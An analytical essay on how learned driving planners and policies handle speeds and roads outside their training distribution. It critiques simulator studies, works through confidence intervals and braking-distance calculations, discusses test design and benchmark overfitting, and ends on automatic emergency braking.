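Unlike the steering networks in the miniature cars, a planner can slow down for a difficult bend, but it also has to judge traffic and braking distances. Two groups have trained such systems on simulated city streets and tested them on simulated highways. Ceresini and colleagues' planner had a slightly lower collision rate outside its training distribution than inside it. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving policies in a simulated town with a large highway, and none completed more than 17% of its drives.

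### A planner trained on 35 hours of city driving

Ceresini and colleagues recorded their training data from a hand-written driving program in a two-dimensional simulator. A formula kept the car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and the Pure Pursuit algorithm steered it along the route. The program was also given the future paths of all other road users, which made its decisions nearly optimal. The team kept only the successful drives, about 19,000 in total, which amount to 35 hours at a mean speed of 6.36 m/s (about 23 km/h).

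The planner does not receive those future paths. It receives one overhead image, in which pixel values give the speeds of other vehicles, and no earlier images. From this it produces its 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature commands. Each acceleration lies between −3 and 2 m/s², and each curvature (the inverse of the turning radius) lies between −0.2 and 0.2 per metre.

The planner generates these commands by *flow matching*, a method that turns random noise into a plausible output in small steps. For each training image, let z be the recorded command sequence and ε a sequence of random numbers. Training picks a random t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

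x = t·z + (1 − t)·ε.

The network receives x, t and the image, and learns to output z − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded commands. For a single command with z = −2, ε = 0.5 and t = 0.4, the mixture is −0.5 and the correct direction is −2.5. Following that direction for the remaining 0.6 gives −0.5 + 0.6 × (−2.5) = −2, the recorded command.

When the planner drives, it has no recorded command to aim for. It starts from x = 0 and, at each of ten steps, adds a tenth of the network's current output to x. A large image network runs once per plan and a much smaller one runs at every step, so a plan takes about 25 ms, half of the 50 ms available.

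### Better scores outside the training distribution

The team used 40 locations in Parma for training and in-distribution (ID) tests and reserved ten others for out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. Each location had ten fixed starting situations. The table includes a cruder version of the planner that takes one full step instead of ten small ones.

| Measure | ID, one step | OOD, one step | ID, ten steps | OOD, ten steps |
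|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives with a collision | 9.25% | 7% | 3.75% | 2.75% |
| Drives entirely on the drivable area | 82% | 96% | 93.75% | 98% |
| Average share of route completed | 92.37% | 93.51% | 98.12% | 98.32% |
| Average jerk while driving | 2.13 m/s³ | 1.65 m/s³ | 1.32 m/s³ | 1.19 m/s³ |

Ceresini and colleagues attribute the good out-of-distribution scores mainly to easier driving. Highways require fewer difficult decisions than city streets and involve fewer close encounters with aggressive drivers. On their project page, Ceresini and colleagues describe the highways as having "no merges, no tight turns, no intersection negotiation".

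The one-step results support this explanation. Taking one step instead of ten makes the commands less accurate. This lowered the share of drives that stayed on the drivable area by almost 12 percentage points in the ID scenes but only 2 points in the OOD scenes, so inaccurate control seems to matter less in the OOD scenes.

The planner's main difficulty in the city was tight turns. It tended to cut the corner and then overshoot, partly because the driving program it imitated also cut corners. On highways it never left the drivable area, so the few out-of-distribution drives in which it did must have been in unfamiliar city scenes.

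In the videos, the car had more trouble staying in the centre of its lane at highway speeds, a weakness that did not show up in the scores. Ceresini and colleagues suggest that the planner had not been trained on the car's behaviour at high speed and that small curvature errors matter more there. A car that steers with a constant curvature error e for a time t drifts sideways by about ½·e·(v·t)². An error of 0.001 per metre, which is 0.5% of the planner's largest curvature command, moves the car 2 cm in one second at 6.36 m/s and 31 cm at 25 m/s.

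None of the scores measures this drift. The drivable area of a multi-lane highway includes the neighbouring lanes, so a car can leave its lane and still count as compliant. The jerk score covers only changes in acceleration and braking.

The simulated car may also have behaved unrealistically at these speeds. Its motion came from a network that approximates how a real Lexus responds to commands. *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Maramotti, Capasso and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar network from the same laboratory. They used it for streets with speed limits of 4 to 8.3 m/s and had not studied how well it generalises. If the highway tests used that network, or one trained at similar speeds, the car's simulated motion was also extrapolated from lower speeds.

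An inaccurate car model can hide serious problems in simulation. Maramotti and colleagues trained one driving policy using their network to model the car and another using a simple filter instead. Both policies reached the goal in every simulated drive, but on the real car the policy trained with the filter sometimes needed a human to keep it on the road.

### How much a few collisions can show

An ID collision rate of 3.75% means 15 collisions in 400 drives. The OOD rate of 2.75% is harder to interpret, because it would mean 2.75 collisions in the stated 100 drives. It would match 11 collisions in 400 drives, so the team may have run more drives than stated, or the figure may be wrong. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the possible counts, calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for rare events.

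| Collisions | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ID, 15 in 400 drives | 3.75% | 2.3–6.1% |
| OOD, if 3 in 100 drives | 3% | 1.0–8.5% |
| OOD, if 11 in 400 drives | 2.75% | 1.5–4.9% |

The ID and OOD intervals overlap widely in both cases. If 26 collisions were divided at random between two groups of 400 drives, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 11 would occur 56% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between collision rates of 3.75% and 2.75%, the team would need about 4,900 drives in each group. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat all drives as independent and the OOD drives came from only ten locations.

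The data therefore do not show that the planner was safer outside its training distribution. With 3 collisions in 100 drives, they are compatible even with a collision rate twice as high outside that distribution as inside it.

The OOD rate also combines highways with unfamiliar city streets, and Ceresini and colleagues do not give separate results. If half of the drives were on highways, the highway collision rate could be anything from zero, if all the collisions happened in the city, to 5.5%, if they all happened on highways.

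Many of the collisions may also have had little to do with the planner's decisions. The most common cause in both groups was aggressive driving by other vehicles. Some appeared right behind the car at a much higher speed and did not brake hard enough, while others cut in with too small a gap. Ceresini and colleagues consider these collisions largely unavoidable. If they are right, the collision rates mostly reflect how often the simulator creates such situations, and a planner that drove noticeably worse on highways could have a similar rate.

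The paper gives the target speeds but not the speeds the planner reached. This matters for collisions from behind, since a planner that drove too slowly for highway traffic would probably be hit more often.

### Stopping within 96 metres

The overhead image extends 96 m in front of the car. Ceresini and colleagues note that this leaves less time to react at high speed, but they do not calculate whether the car could stop in that distance. Their figures suggest that it could not do so from the top target speed of 90 km/h (25 m/s). The hardest braking the planner can command is 3 m/s², so even without any delay the car needs

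25²/(2·3) = 104 m.

If it starts full braking at the moment a stationary obstacle enters the image, it reaches the obstacle at

√(25² − 2·3·96) = 7 m/s, or about 25 km/h.

A delay makes this worse:

| Delay before full braking | Distance needed from 25 m/s | Speed at the obstacle | Highest speed that allows a stop within 96 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 m | 7.0 m/s | 24.0 m/s (86 km/h) |
| 0.5 s | 117 m | 11.1 m/s | 22.5 m/s (81 km/h) |

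The planner's range of commands sets the limit, not the tyres. A car braking at 7 m/s² can stop in only 45 m from the same speed, so a separate emergency braking system could still prevent the collision.

The planner might also brake too late. At 50 km/h, full braking at 3 m/s² stops the car in 32 m, so an obstacle at the edge of the image does not yet require hard braking. At 90 km/h, an obstacle at the same distance requires full braking immediately. Only the speed input distinguishes the two cases, and at 90 km/h its value is outside the planner's training range.

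Ordinary highway traffic would not reveal the problem. A car at 25 m/s that catches up with another at 20 m/s only has to slow by 5 m/s, which takes about 4 m of the gap between them. A planner could therefore complete many highway drives without a collision and still be unable to stop for a broken-down car. The published results do not show how many highway drives, if any, included a stationary obstacle.

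### A highway town driven at 20 km/h

Huang and colleagues trained their policies by reinforcement learning in Town 2, a small European-style town in the driving simulator CARLA. The traffic consisted of 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. They then tested the policies in four unfamiliar towns, including Town 4, which has a large highway layout.

They compared three policies in every town, which differed mainly in the reward they received during training:

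- One had a hand-written reward for smooth driving.
- Another had a reward from the group's earlier system, *VLM-RL* (2024), in which a model that compares images with text gives a higher reward when the overhead view matches a description of a clear road better than a description of a crash.
- The policy with the new reward also learned from a larger model that describes hazards in the camera images, such as a pedestrian crossing the road.

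Each figure in the table comes from ten routes driven by three separately trained copies of the policy. The first number is the share of successful drives and the second is the average speed at collision.

| Town | Hand-written reward | Earlier text-based reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 2 (training) | 40%, 6.1 km/h | 40%, 10.1 km/h | 57%, 1.8 km/h |
| Town 1 | 30%, 4.9 km/h | 3%, 10.6 km/h | 3%, 1.6 km/h |
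| Town 3 | 10%, 15.3 km/h | 7%, 18.2 km/h | 10%, 11.0 km/h |
| Town 4 (highway) | 10%, 15.2 km/h | 17%, 8.5 km/h | 7%, 3.6 km/h |
| Town 5 (multi-level) | 7%, 8.0 km/h | 0%, 6.8 km/h | 3%, 3.6 km/h |

The new reward gave the lowest collision speed in every town but did not improve the success rate in unfamiliar ones. The small number of drives limits these comparisons. In Town 4, the success rates correspond to 3, 5 and 2 successful drives out of 30, and each collision speed is an average over seven or eight collisions.

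Huang and colleagues call Towns 4 and 5 the most challenging for all methods. The success rates support this for Town 5, but two of the three policies succeeded at least as often in Town 4 as in Town 3. The stronger evidence for Town 4 is that every policy completed a smaller share of its routes there (18% to 27%) than in any other town.

However, the policies also drove farther in Town 4 before their drives ended, averaging 355 to 495 m compared with 128 to 187 m in the training town. Each policy had fewer collisions per kilometre in Town 4 (0.5 to 0.7 across policies) than in the training town (0.7 to 4.7), calculated by dividing average collisions by average distance. Part of the difficulty of Town 4 therefore comes from its long routes, which give a policy more opportunities to fail.

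An earlier test by the same group, in *VLM-RL*, shows the same effect. Its distances imply that routes in Town 4 were seven to nine times as long as those in Town 2. The policy with the text-based reward succeeded in 93% of drives in Town 2. If its chance of failure per kilometre had stayed the same, its success rate in Town 4 would have been about 58%. The actual rate was 70%, though it varied widely between training runs.

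That earlier test had only cars as traffic. When Huang and colleagues added pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles and retrained the policy, its success rate fell from 93% to 40% in Town 2 and from 70% to 17% in Town 4. A low score in Town 4, the highway town, can therefore be due mostly to the traffic rather than the highway.

In Town 4, 18 to 20 of each policy's 30 drives failed without a collision. The stated rules also end a drive when the car is more than 3 m from the lane centre or stays below 1 km/h for over 90 seconds, so these two conditions probably caused most of the failures.

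The test also involved little increase in speed. The policies averaged 19 to 20 km/h in Town 4, which is below the Parma planner's mean training speed. They receive their current speed but not the speed limit, and the two text-based rewards set the target speed as a share of a fixed maximum. These inputs don't indicate that a highway allows faster driving, whereas the Parma planner's image input includes the speed limit.

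Several other conditions differ between the two tests:

| | Parma planner | Policies in Town 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Imitation of a driving program | Trial and error |
| Training locations | 40 in one city | One small town |
| Speed in the OOD test | Targets up to 90 km/h | Average of 19–20 km/h |
| Route information | Route drawn on an image that reaches 96 m ahead | Points on the next 30 m of the route |
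| OOD locations | Highways and city streets combined | One highway town |
| Main result | Collisions in 2.75% of drives | Success in 7–17% of drives |

The systems also differed in how well they drove in familiar settings. The Parma planner completed 98% of its routes on average in familiar scenes, while the best of the three policies in *DriveVLM-RL* succeeded in only 57% of drives in the town where it was trained. That policy's failures in Town 4 may reflect general weaknesses that longer routes made more visible.

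### What could explain the Parma planner's transfer

Easier roads can explain good scores, but the planner still had to produce sensible commands at speeds absent from its training data. Ceresini and colleagues offer two hypotheses for how it did so. One is that the overhead image removes visual detail and leaves mainly geometry, so behaviors such as slowing down near obstacles carry over from streets to highways. The other is that flow matching produces a smooth function, so the outputs get worse gradually rather than suddenly in unfamiliar situations.

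An overhead image is not enough by itself, since the policies of Huang and colleagues also received one and did badly in all the unfamiliar towns. The image may still have helped the Parma planner, but testing this would require comparing that planner with one that uses camera images on the same highways.

The one-step results partly test the flow-matching hypothesis. At the start, x contains only noise, which the planner sets to zero. The network's best output is then the average of all recorded command sequences that fit the image, as it is for an ordinary network trained with squared error. The one-step version had more collisions than the ten-step version, but its collision rate was also no higher in the OOD scenes than in the ID scenes. The transfer therefore doesn't seem to depend on generating commands in many small steps. Training by flow matching may still have made the network smoother,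 but a smooth network can be wrong, like the one that continued the braking-distance curve in a straight line.

Another possible explanation is the noise that the team added to the training images. They randomly shifted the positions and speeds of other vehicles to imitate the errors of real sensors. Capasso, Bacchiani and Broggi, working at the same laboratory, had earlier trained a policy to enter roundabouts (*From Simulation to Real World Maneuver Execution using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Adding noise to the vehicles, the planned path and the shape of the entry lanes raised its success rate on an unfamiliar roundabout from 89.1% to 97.9%. That policy learned by trial and error and drove at low speeds, so the result only suggests that noise could have helped on highways. Retraining the Parma planner without the noise and repeating the highway drives would test this directly.

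## Separating speed from what changes with it

The highway drives of Ceresini and colleagues were a confounded test of speed, because the road type, map region and closing speed of other vehicles all changed along with the target speeds. A test that isolates speed has to hold these other conditions constant and measure how hard fast driving is for a model trained on it.

### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

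Let R(a, b) be the failure rate of a model trained on condition a and tested on condition b. A tester who trains a model on slow driving and tests it at both speeds measures the raw change, R(low, high) − R(low, low). With a reference model trained on fast driving, the tester can split this change into two parts:

R(low, high) − R(low, low) = [R(high, high) − R(low, low)] + [R(low, high) − R(high, high)].

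The first bracket is the *difficulty* of fast driving, measured with models that each drive at the speed they trained on. The second is *unfamiliarity*, the extra failures of a model trained only on slow driving.

The failure rates in this example are invented:

| | Tested on slow driving | Tested on fast driving |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on slow driving | 4% | 3% |
| Trained on fast driving | not needed | 0.5% |

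The slow-trained model's failure rate is 4% at low speed and 3% at high speed, so a tester without the reference model would report an improvement of 1 percentage point. But fast driving is much easier here, perhaps because the fast roads are straight, and the reference model's failure rate at high speed is only 0.5%. The easier driving lowers the failure rate by 3.5 points, from 4% to 0.5%, and the lack of fast training raises it by 2.5 points, from 0.5% to 3%. The lack of fast training therefore accounts for five out of six of the slow-trained model's failures at high speed.

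This hidden drawback is easier to detect than the apparent improvement. A tester needs about 430 drives with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3% and 0.5%. The same chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 3% takes about 5,300 drives at each speed.

Easier conditions also masked part of the effect of unfamiliarity in the miniature-car experiment by Tampuu and colleagues. Their three-image network trained on fast laps had 8 collisions on fast laps and 19 on slow laps, an increase of 11. The network trained on slow laps had no collisions on them, so slow laps were easier by 8 collisions when each network drove at its training speed, and unfamiliarity added 19.

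A reference model can also show that unfamiliarity is not the problem. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under realistic changes, has an example of each outcome. Models that locate wheat in field photographs scored 49.6% on unfamiliar locations, but 63.3% when their training data included such locations, so the photographs themselves were not especially hard. Other models used records of police stops in New York to predict which pedestrians carried a weapon. Their accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences. *WILDS* attributes the differences to noisier data for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

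The reference model needs enough of the new data in its training set. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) examined whether a new set of test images differed from the original images. Researchers added 1,010 of the new images to the training set and tested on the rest. Accuracy was 85.06% and 85.36% in two attempts, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. This suggests that unfamiliarity mattered little, but the new images made up only about 2% of the enlarged training set. In a speed test, a few minutes of fast driving mixed into hours of slow driving would be a similarly weak reference.

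The reference model also needs its own tuning. *WILDS* used the settings it chose for unfamiliar data in its reference models too, which it notes made the measured gaps slightly too small.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a change in error into three parts, according to cause: a larger share of hard cases that training covered well, a changed relation between input and correct output, and cases that training covered rarely or not at all. For a steering policy that receives one image and no speed reading, a larger share of sharp bends would fall under the first part, the need to steer earlier under the second, and motion blur under the third. Like reweighting, the method fails if speed is an input and the two speed ranges do not overlap.

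None of these calculations removes confounding. If the fast data come from highways and the slow data from city streets, the unfamiliarity term includes the effect of unfamiliar roads as well as unfamiliar speeds. Separating the two effects requires controlling the test conditions.

### Changing one condition at a time

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) describe a driving scene by five factors: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They trained camera-based policies on one combination, such as a rural road on a dry summer day with cars, then tested them in closed loop on scenes that differed from it in one, two or three factors.

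Every test condition had 100 runs, with each run lasting up to 200 simulator steps, or about 6.7 seconds. A run succeeded if the car completed all the steps. A collision or leaving the road, for example, ended the run early. The table gives the average drop in success compared with the training conditions.

| Change from training to test | Factors changed | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 1 | 31.15% |
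| Day to night | 1 | 31.00% |
| Summer to spring | 1 | 15.23% |
| Cars to animals | 1 | 10.27% |
| Dry to rain | 1 | 6.86% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 2 | 28.63% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 2 | 81.02% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 3 | 22.3% |

If urban surroundings and darkness acted independently, together they would reduce success by about 52%, but the measured drop with both was smaller than with either alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges visible again. The direction of the change also matters, since switching from night to day reduced success by 67.4%, more than twice the drop from day to night.

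Speed is not among the five factors, so these results don't show how the policies would handle faster driving. Speed has no natural division into two or three categories, so adding it as a factor would mean testing at several speeds inside and outside the training range. Mallak and Maalouf recommend finer and possibly continuous factors for future work.

It is also hard to change one factor without changing others. Mallak and Maalouf's simulator builds its scenes from real recordings, so a day scene and a night scene may come from different streets with different traffic. Similarly, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested ways to produce images with one chosen change, such as a new background, in *Dataset Interfaces*. Several obvious methods often introduced other changes that made the results hard to interpret.

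Other drivers usually behave differently on a highway than on a city street. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) kept the scenes the same and replaced only the program that controls the surrounding traffic. A planner trained through self-play, in which copies of the same policy control every vehicle, caused almost no collisions among its own copies. Its collision rate was about ten times higher among vehicles that followed a simple car-following formula, and training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. A planner could therefore fail on a highway because of unfamiliar traffic, even if it drove no faster than in training.

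### Pairing each route with a twin

The simulator benchmark *Fail2Drive* controls conditions more tightly. It has 100 pairs of short routes, and the routes in each pair share a location and traffic. One is an ordinary scenario, and the other contains a single deliberate change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a car parked at an odd angle.

Across the seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes. For the four strongest models, the benchmark also reports a combined score by type of change:

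| Type of change | Example | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| A new behaviour is necessary | Stopping at a completely blocked road | −53.6% |
| An unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | An altered construction site | −33.6% |
| An unfamiliar reason to brake | An animal crossing the road | −7.2% |
| An irrelevant object | Construction in a neighbouring lane | Minor |

The most extreme case was a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero.

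*Fail2Drive* has no reference model trained on the changed routes, but it includes a rule-based driver whose score fell by only 1.7% on them. The changed routes are therefore solvable, and difficulty alone need not cause a large drop. However, the rule-based driver reads object positions directly from the simulator, and *Fail2Drive* extended the driver's rules to handle the new scenarios. Its result does not show how well a camera-based model would do after training on the changed routes.

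Newer models drive better on both kinds of route but still lose a similar proportion of their score. In the results collected in *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the best learned model scored 93.3 on ordinary routes and 78.3 on changed ones, a drop of 16.0%, which is close to the original average of 16.3%.

The same design would suit a speed test in which a model drives each route once at a low target speed and once at a high one. Pairing the two runs on each route removes much of the random variation between routes. In an invented example, a model fails 18 of 100 routes at both speeds, 2 only at low speed and 10 only at high speed. If the runs at each speed were treated as separate groups, chance could easily explain the difference between 20 and 28 failures (p ≈ 0.19). But the outcome differed between speeds on only 12 routes, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would be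 unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.04).

The tester still has to decide what "the same conditions" means at two speeds. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road when the car is 40 m away. With the delay and deceleration from the first stopping-distance example, the car needs 23.6 m to stop from 15 m/s but 79.3 m from 30 m/s. No driver could avoid the collision by braking at the higher speed, so the test mainly measures a physical limit. The tester could instead have the pedestrian step out when the car is 2.67 seconds away at either speed. The faster car then has 80 m, just enough to stop, and the test measures whether the model brakes early and hard enough.

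A paired speed test also requires a car that drives at the speed the tester requests. *Can Users Specify Driving Speed?* (Shao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bench2Drive-Speed, a benchmark for systems that accept a desired speed. The benchmark has 48 routes and supplies a requested speed at every step, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). One score measures how closely the car follows the requested speed, while the usual scores still penalise collisions and other infractions. For a system that cannot accept requests, the first score shows only how often its normal speed happens to match the requested one.

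Bench2Drive-Speed measures how well a system follows requests, not how safely it drives at unfamiliar speeds. A tester could measure safety at unfamiliar speeds by removing all fast driving from the training data and then requesting high speeds on familiar routes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes the original Bench2Drive as a kind of "training" benchmark because models have already seen its towns. That familiarity is a weakness in a general test of robustness, but it helps in a speed test because a new town would add a change other than speed.

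### A grid around the training range

Testing at two speeds can show whether a model gets worse, but not the speed at which it starts to fail. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) mapped where failures begin as one racing car's engine power and mass change in the simulator Gran Turismo 7. During training, both varied randomly between 75% and 125% of their normal values. The test grid covered 50% to 150% of both.

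Grooten and colleagues' method, SPARC, adapts to the car by using its last 50 observations and actions. A rival method, RMA, uses the same information but learns in two stages. Outside the training range, SPARC completed a lap in 99.90% of attempts and RMA in 99.17%. The test used 21 values for each property, which gives 441 combinations, 320 of them outside that range. Grooten and colleagues trained each method three times, so the percentages correspond to 1 failure in 960 attempts for SPARC and 8 in 960 for RMA.

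RMA averaged 99.17% and was reliable on most of the grid. It had trouble mainly in one corner, where the car was light and the engine powerful. A developer planning to use such a car would learn more from the map than from the average.

The map also shows why distance from the training range is hard to define. A car with 150% of the normal power and 50% of the normal mass has three times the normal power-to-mass ratio, while the highest ratio in training was 1.67 times normal. But a car with 150% of both has the normal ratio. Of the 320 combinations outside the training range, 194 have a ratio that also occurred within it, so most of the grid was less unfamiliar than its limits suggest.

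Lateral acceleration depends on both speed and bend radius. If a model has trained at up to 20 m/s in bends with a radius of at least 100 m, the lateral acceleration in its training data is at most 4 m/s². At 25 m/s, a bend with a radius of 400 m requires only 1.6 m/s², but one with a radius of 100 m requires 6.3 m/s². A test that averaged results over both bends could miss a failure in the tighter one.

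In a second test, Grooten and colleagues held out the most unusual 20% of about 500 car models. The test was much harder on some tracks. On the 25 km Nürburgring, SPARC completed laps with 89.0% of the held-out cars and RMA with 78.0%.

On a short track of dirt and tarmac, a policy that received each car's true specifications was the fastest with familiar cars but completed laps with only 85.3% of the unfamiliar ones. A policy without this information completed laps with all of them. One likely reason for the difference is that the unfamiliar cars' specifications were outside the training range, as a speed reading can be.

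### Searching for failures

Paired routes and grids find failures only in the conditions the tester chose in advance. An adversarial search instead repeatedly changes a scene to make the car crash. The search in *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the paths of a few nearby vehicles, while a learned traffic model keeps their movements realistic.

Guo and colleagues applied the search to three driving policies at the same intensity:

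| Policy | Runs with a collision | Average relative speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based lane following | 51.43% | 2.11 m/s |
| Car-following formula | 51.43% | 2.23 m/s |
| BITS, a partly learned policy | 25.71% | 19.70 m/s |

BITS crashed half as often as the others, but its crashes were far more severe. For the same vehicles, a collision at 19.70 m/s involves roughly 80 times the kinetic energy of one at 2.2 m/s. BITS would rank first by number of collisions but probably last by severity.

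Guo and colleagues conclude that the learned policy is brittle in high-speed situations. That may be true, but the relative speed at impact is not the car's own speed. Two cars that each travel at 10 m/s and meet head-on have a relative speed of 20 m/s. The percentages match 9 and 18 collisions in 35 runs, so the average for BITS may come from as few as nine crashes.

Those crashes may also be unrealistic. When Guo and colleagues compared their search with earlier methods, they treated impact speeds above 17 m/s as a sign that some of those methods were producing unrealistic collisions. But they interpreted a similar impact speed in the BITS test as a weakness of the policy. We would need to look at the individual crashes to decide between these explanations.

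The collision rate in an adversarial search depends on how good the search is, so it doesn't estimate the rate on real roads. In the comparison of search methods on city recordings, collision rates ranged from 1.2% to 60.3%. A search is better than a held-out set at finding rare and severe failures, but worse for estimating how often a model fails in a defined range of conditions. To study the effect of speed with a search, a tester could run it with equal effort at low and high speeds, on both the model trained at low speeds and a reference model.

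### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Two models can swap ranks when the tester changes the scenes or the metric. The table uses results from Distelzweig and colleagues, *Fail2Drive*, and Ling and colleagues. Higher scores are better.

| Models | One way to compare them | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| PDM (rule-based) and PPO (self-play) | Randomly chosen scenes: 63.9 and 58.1 | Scenes with many interactions: 24.1 and 45.1 |
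| ORION and TF++ | Drop on changed routes: 7.7% and 16.5% | Score on changed routes: 48.5 and 67.5 |
| TFv6 and BevAD | Ordinary routes: 91.7 and 85.3 | Changed routes: 74.8 and 74.9 |

TF++ scored higher than ORION on the changed routes, although its score dropped more. ORION scored only 52.5 on ordinary routes, so its score had less room to fall, and reporting only the drop would make it look more robust than TF++. A developer choosing a model should look at the score on the changed routes, while a researcher studying the effect of the change also needs the drop.

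The choice of score can hide a decline even for a single model. On the changed routes of *Fail2Drive*, the driving score of TCP, an older model, fell by only 0.8%, but its success rate fell by 19.7%. The related Bench2Drive counts a route as a success only if the driving score is perfect. Under such a rule, small infractions on routes that the model previously drove perfectly can reduce the success rate much more than the average score.

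How far the test goes beyond the training range matters just as much, as the braking-distance example showed. Mallak and Maalouf similarly found that results depended on how many factors changed from training. When one factor changed, a policy trained on snowy winter scenes succeeded in 97.95% of runs, and a policy trained on dry summer scenes succeeded in 65.48%. When three factors changed, the rates were 40.49% and 36.25%. Averaged over all unfamiliar conditions, the summer policy was slightly better. The comparison is not entirely fair, because one change from winter leads to different scenes than one change from summer.

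### Tuning to a known test

A held-out shift tests how a model handles unexpected conditions only as long as its developers don't anticipate the shift. Once they know that the test uses speeds above 20 m/s, they can design for it, for example by adding the square of speed as an input or by simulating fast driving. This is sensible if higher speed is what they care about, but success on the test is then weak evidence of how the model would handle ice or a heavy load.

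*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes how this happened with VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images. Its creators arranged the data so that the usual answers to each type of question differed between training and test. According to the paper, almost all published methods relied on knowledge of how the split was made. For instance, if "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, a method can gain points just by favouring other answers. The dataset had no official validation set, so almost all researchers also used the test set to choose between versions of their models.

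Choosing the version with the best test result can show an apparent improvement even when no version is better than the others. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a planner that all fail in 5% of fast drives, and tests each on 200 fast drives. Each version fails 10 times on average, but if the failures are independent, the best result will typically be only about 4 failures. The developer would report a failure rate of 2%, but the chosen version would still fail in about 5% of new fast drives.

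The experiment by Guo and colleagues shows a gap of this kind with real policies. They retrained the rule-based lane-following policy on crashes that the search had found, and chose their settings on the same group of scenes. Collisions on those scenes fell by 100% under the weaker attacks and by 43% under the stronger ones, while collisions on separate scenes fell by 30% to 37.5%. The same search program produced the attacks in both groups of scenes, so the experiment does not show whether the policy would handle a different kind of attack.

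*WILDS* reduces the problem by using one unfamiliar set for tuning and a different one for the final test. In its wildlife dataset, the training, tuning and test photographs come from separate groups of cameras. A researcher testing speed could similarly train a model on drives below 15 m/s, tune it on drives between 15 and 20 m/s, and keep drives above 20 m/s for the final test. *WILDS* found that tuning on unfamiliar data worked as well as or better than tuning on familiar data, but it cites an earlier comparison on other datasets that found the opposite.

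*Fail2Drive* forbids training on its routes, scenarios and new objects. But the routes are public, so developers can still run the benchmark repeatedly and keep whichever model scores best. The same risk exists wherever the test speeds are fixed and known in advance, as in emergency-braking ratings. A final set of speeds and routes that developers see only once would protect against this better.

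### Speed and road type together

A common objection to isolated tests is that they create situations that hardly ever occur. Cars rarely drive at 100 km/h through a narrow city street, and a planner that fails there may be safe on a highway. Artificial tests may also predict real performance poorly. *SHIFT15M* (2021), which introduced a dataset of fashion images, cites a study that found no correlation between robustness to artificial changes and robustness to natural ones.

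Isolated tests can also miss failures that appear only when conditions change together. *WILDS* found that accuracy on satellite images differed between world regions only when the test images also came from a different period. Combining two changes had no such effect in a dataset of product reviews. *WILDS* therefore recommends testing the combinations that occur in practice. Mallak and Maalouf's results support this, since the drops for single factors did not predict the drops for pairs.

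These are good reasons to run realistic highway tests, but developers need controlled tests too. A highway test estimates how well a planner will do on highways like those tested. If the planner fails, only a controlled comparison can show whether the developer should collect data from faster driving, more highway scenes or more varied traffic. A test that changes only speed can also reveal weaknesses that don't show up on easy roads, such as late braking for stationary obstacles.

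Real traffic offers a compromise because road type and speed do not always change together. Highways slow down in heavy traffic, and some roads have speed limits that vary during the day. In another invented example, a planner trained on city streets fails in 1% of city drives at 50 km/h, 2% of highway drives at 50 km/h and 6% of highway drives at 100 km/h. Comparing only the city drives with the fast highway drives would show a rise of 5 percentage points but would not separate the effect of the road from that of faster traffic. With the slow highway drives included, 1 point can be attributed to the change of road, and the other 4 appear when the traffic speeds up. Those 4 points still include the effects of larger gaps and different lane changes in flowing traffic, which a simulator could hold constant. If a reference model trained on fast highway driving failed in 2% of the fast drives,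 the planner's unfamiliarity with such driving would account for 4 percentage points of its 6% failure rate.

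## Automatic emergency braking when test speeds were raised

About 90% of new cars in the United States have some form of automatic emergency braking, so safety organisations can test finished products at a range of speeds. Manufacturers rarely publish the speeds in their training data, so "higher" in these tests means above the range of earlier tests, not necessarily above the training range.

### From detection to braking

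The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, describes automatic emergency braking in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The system uses a camera, and often a radar, to warn the driver when a collision is imminent. It brakes if the driver does not respond, and adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

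The hand-written rules that decide when to brake can use the *time to collision*, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. Since the braking distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/(2a), a car approaching a stationary object must start to brake when the time to collision is v/(2a), which grows in proportion to speed. With a = 7 m/s²:

| Speed | Time to collision when full braking must start | Distance to the object |
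|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 0.8 s | 8.8 m |
| 70 km/h (43 mph) | 1.4 s | 27.0 m |
| 100 km/h (62 mph) | 2.0 s | 55.1 m |

A rule that always brakes 1 second before a predicted collision would stop the car from 40 km/h, but from 70 km/h the car would hit the object at 37 km/h. A failure at higher speed may therefore have nothing to do with the learned part, which is usually the detector.

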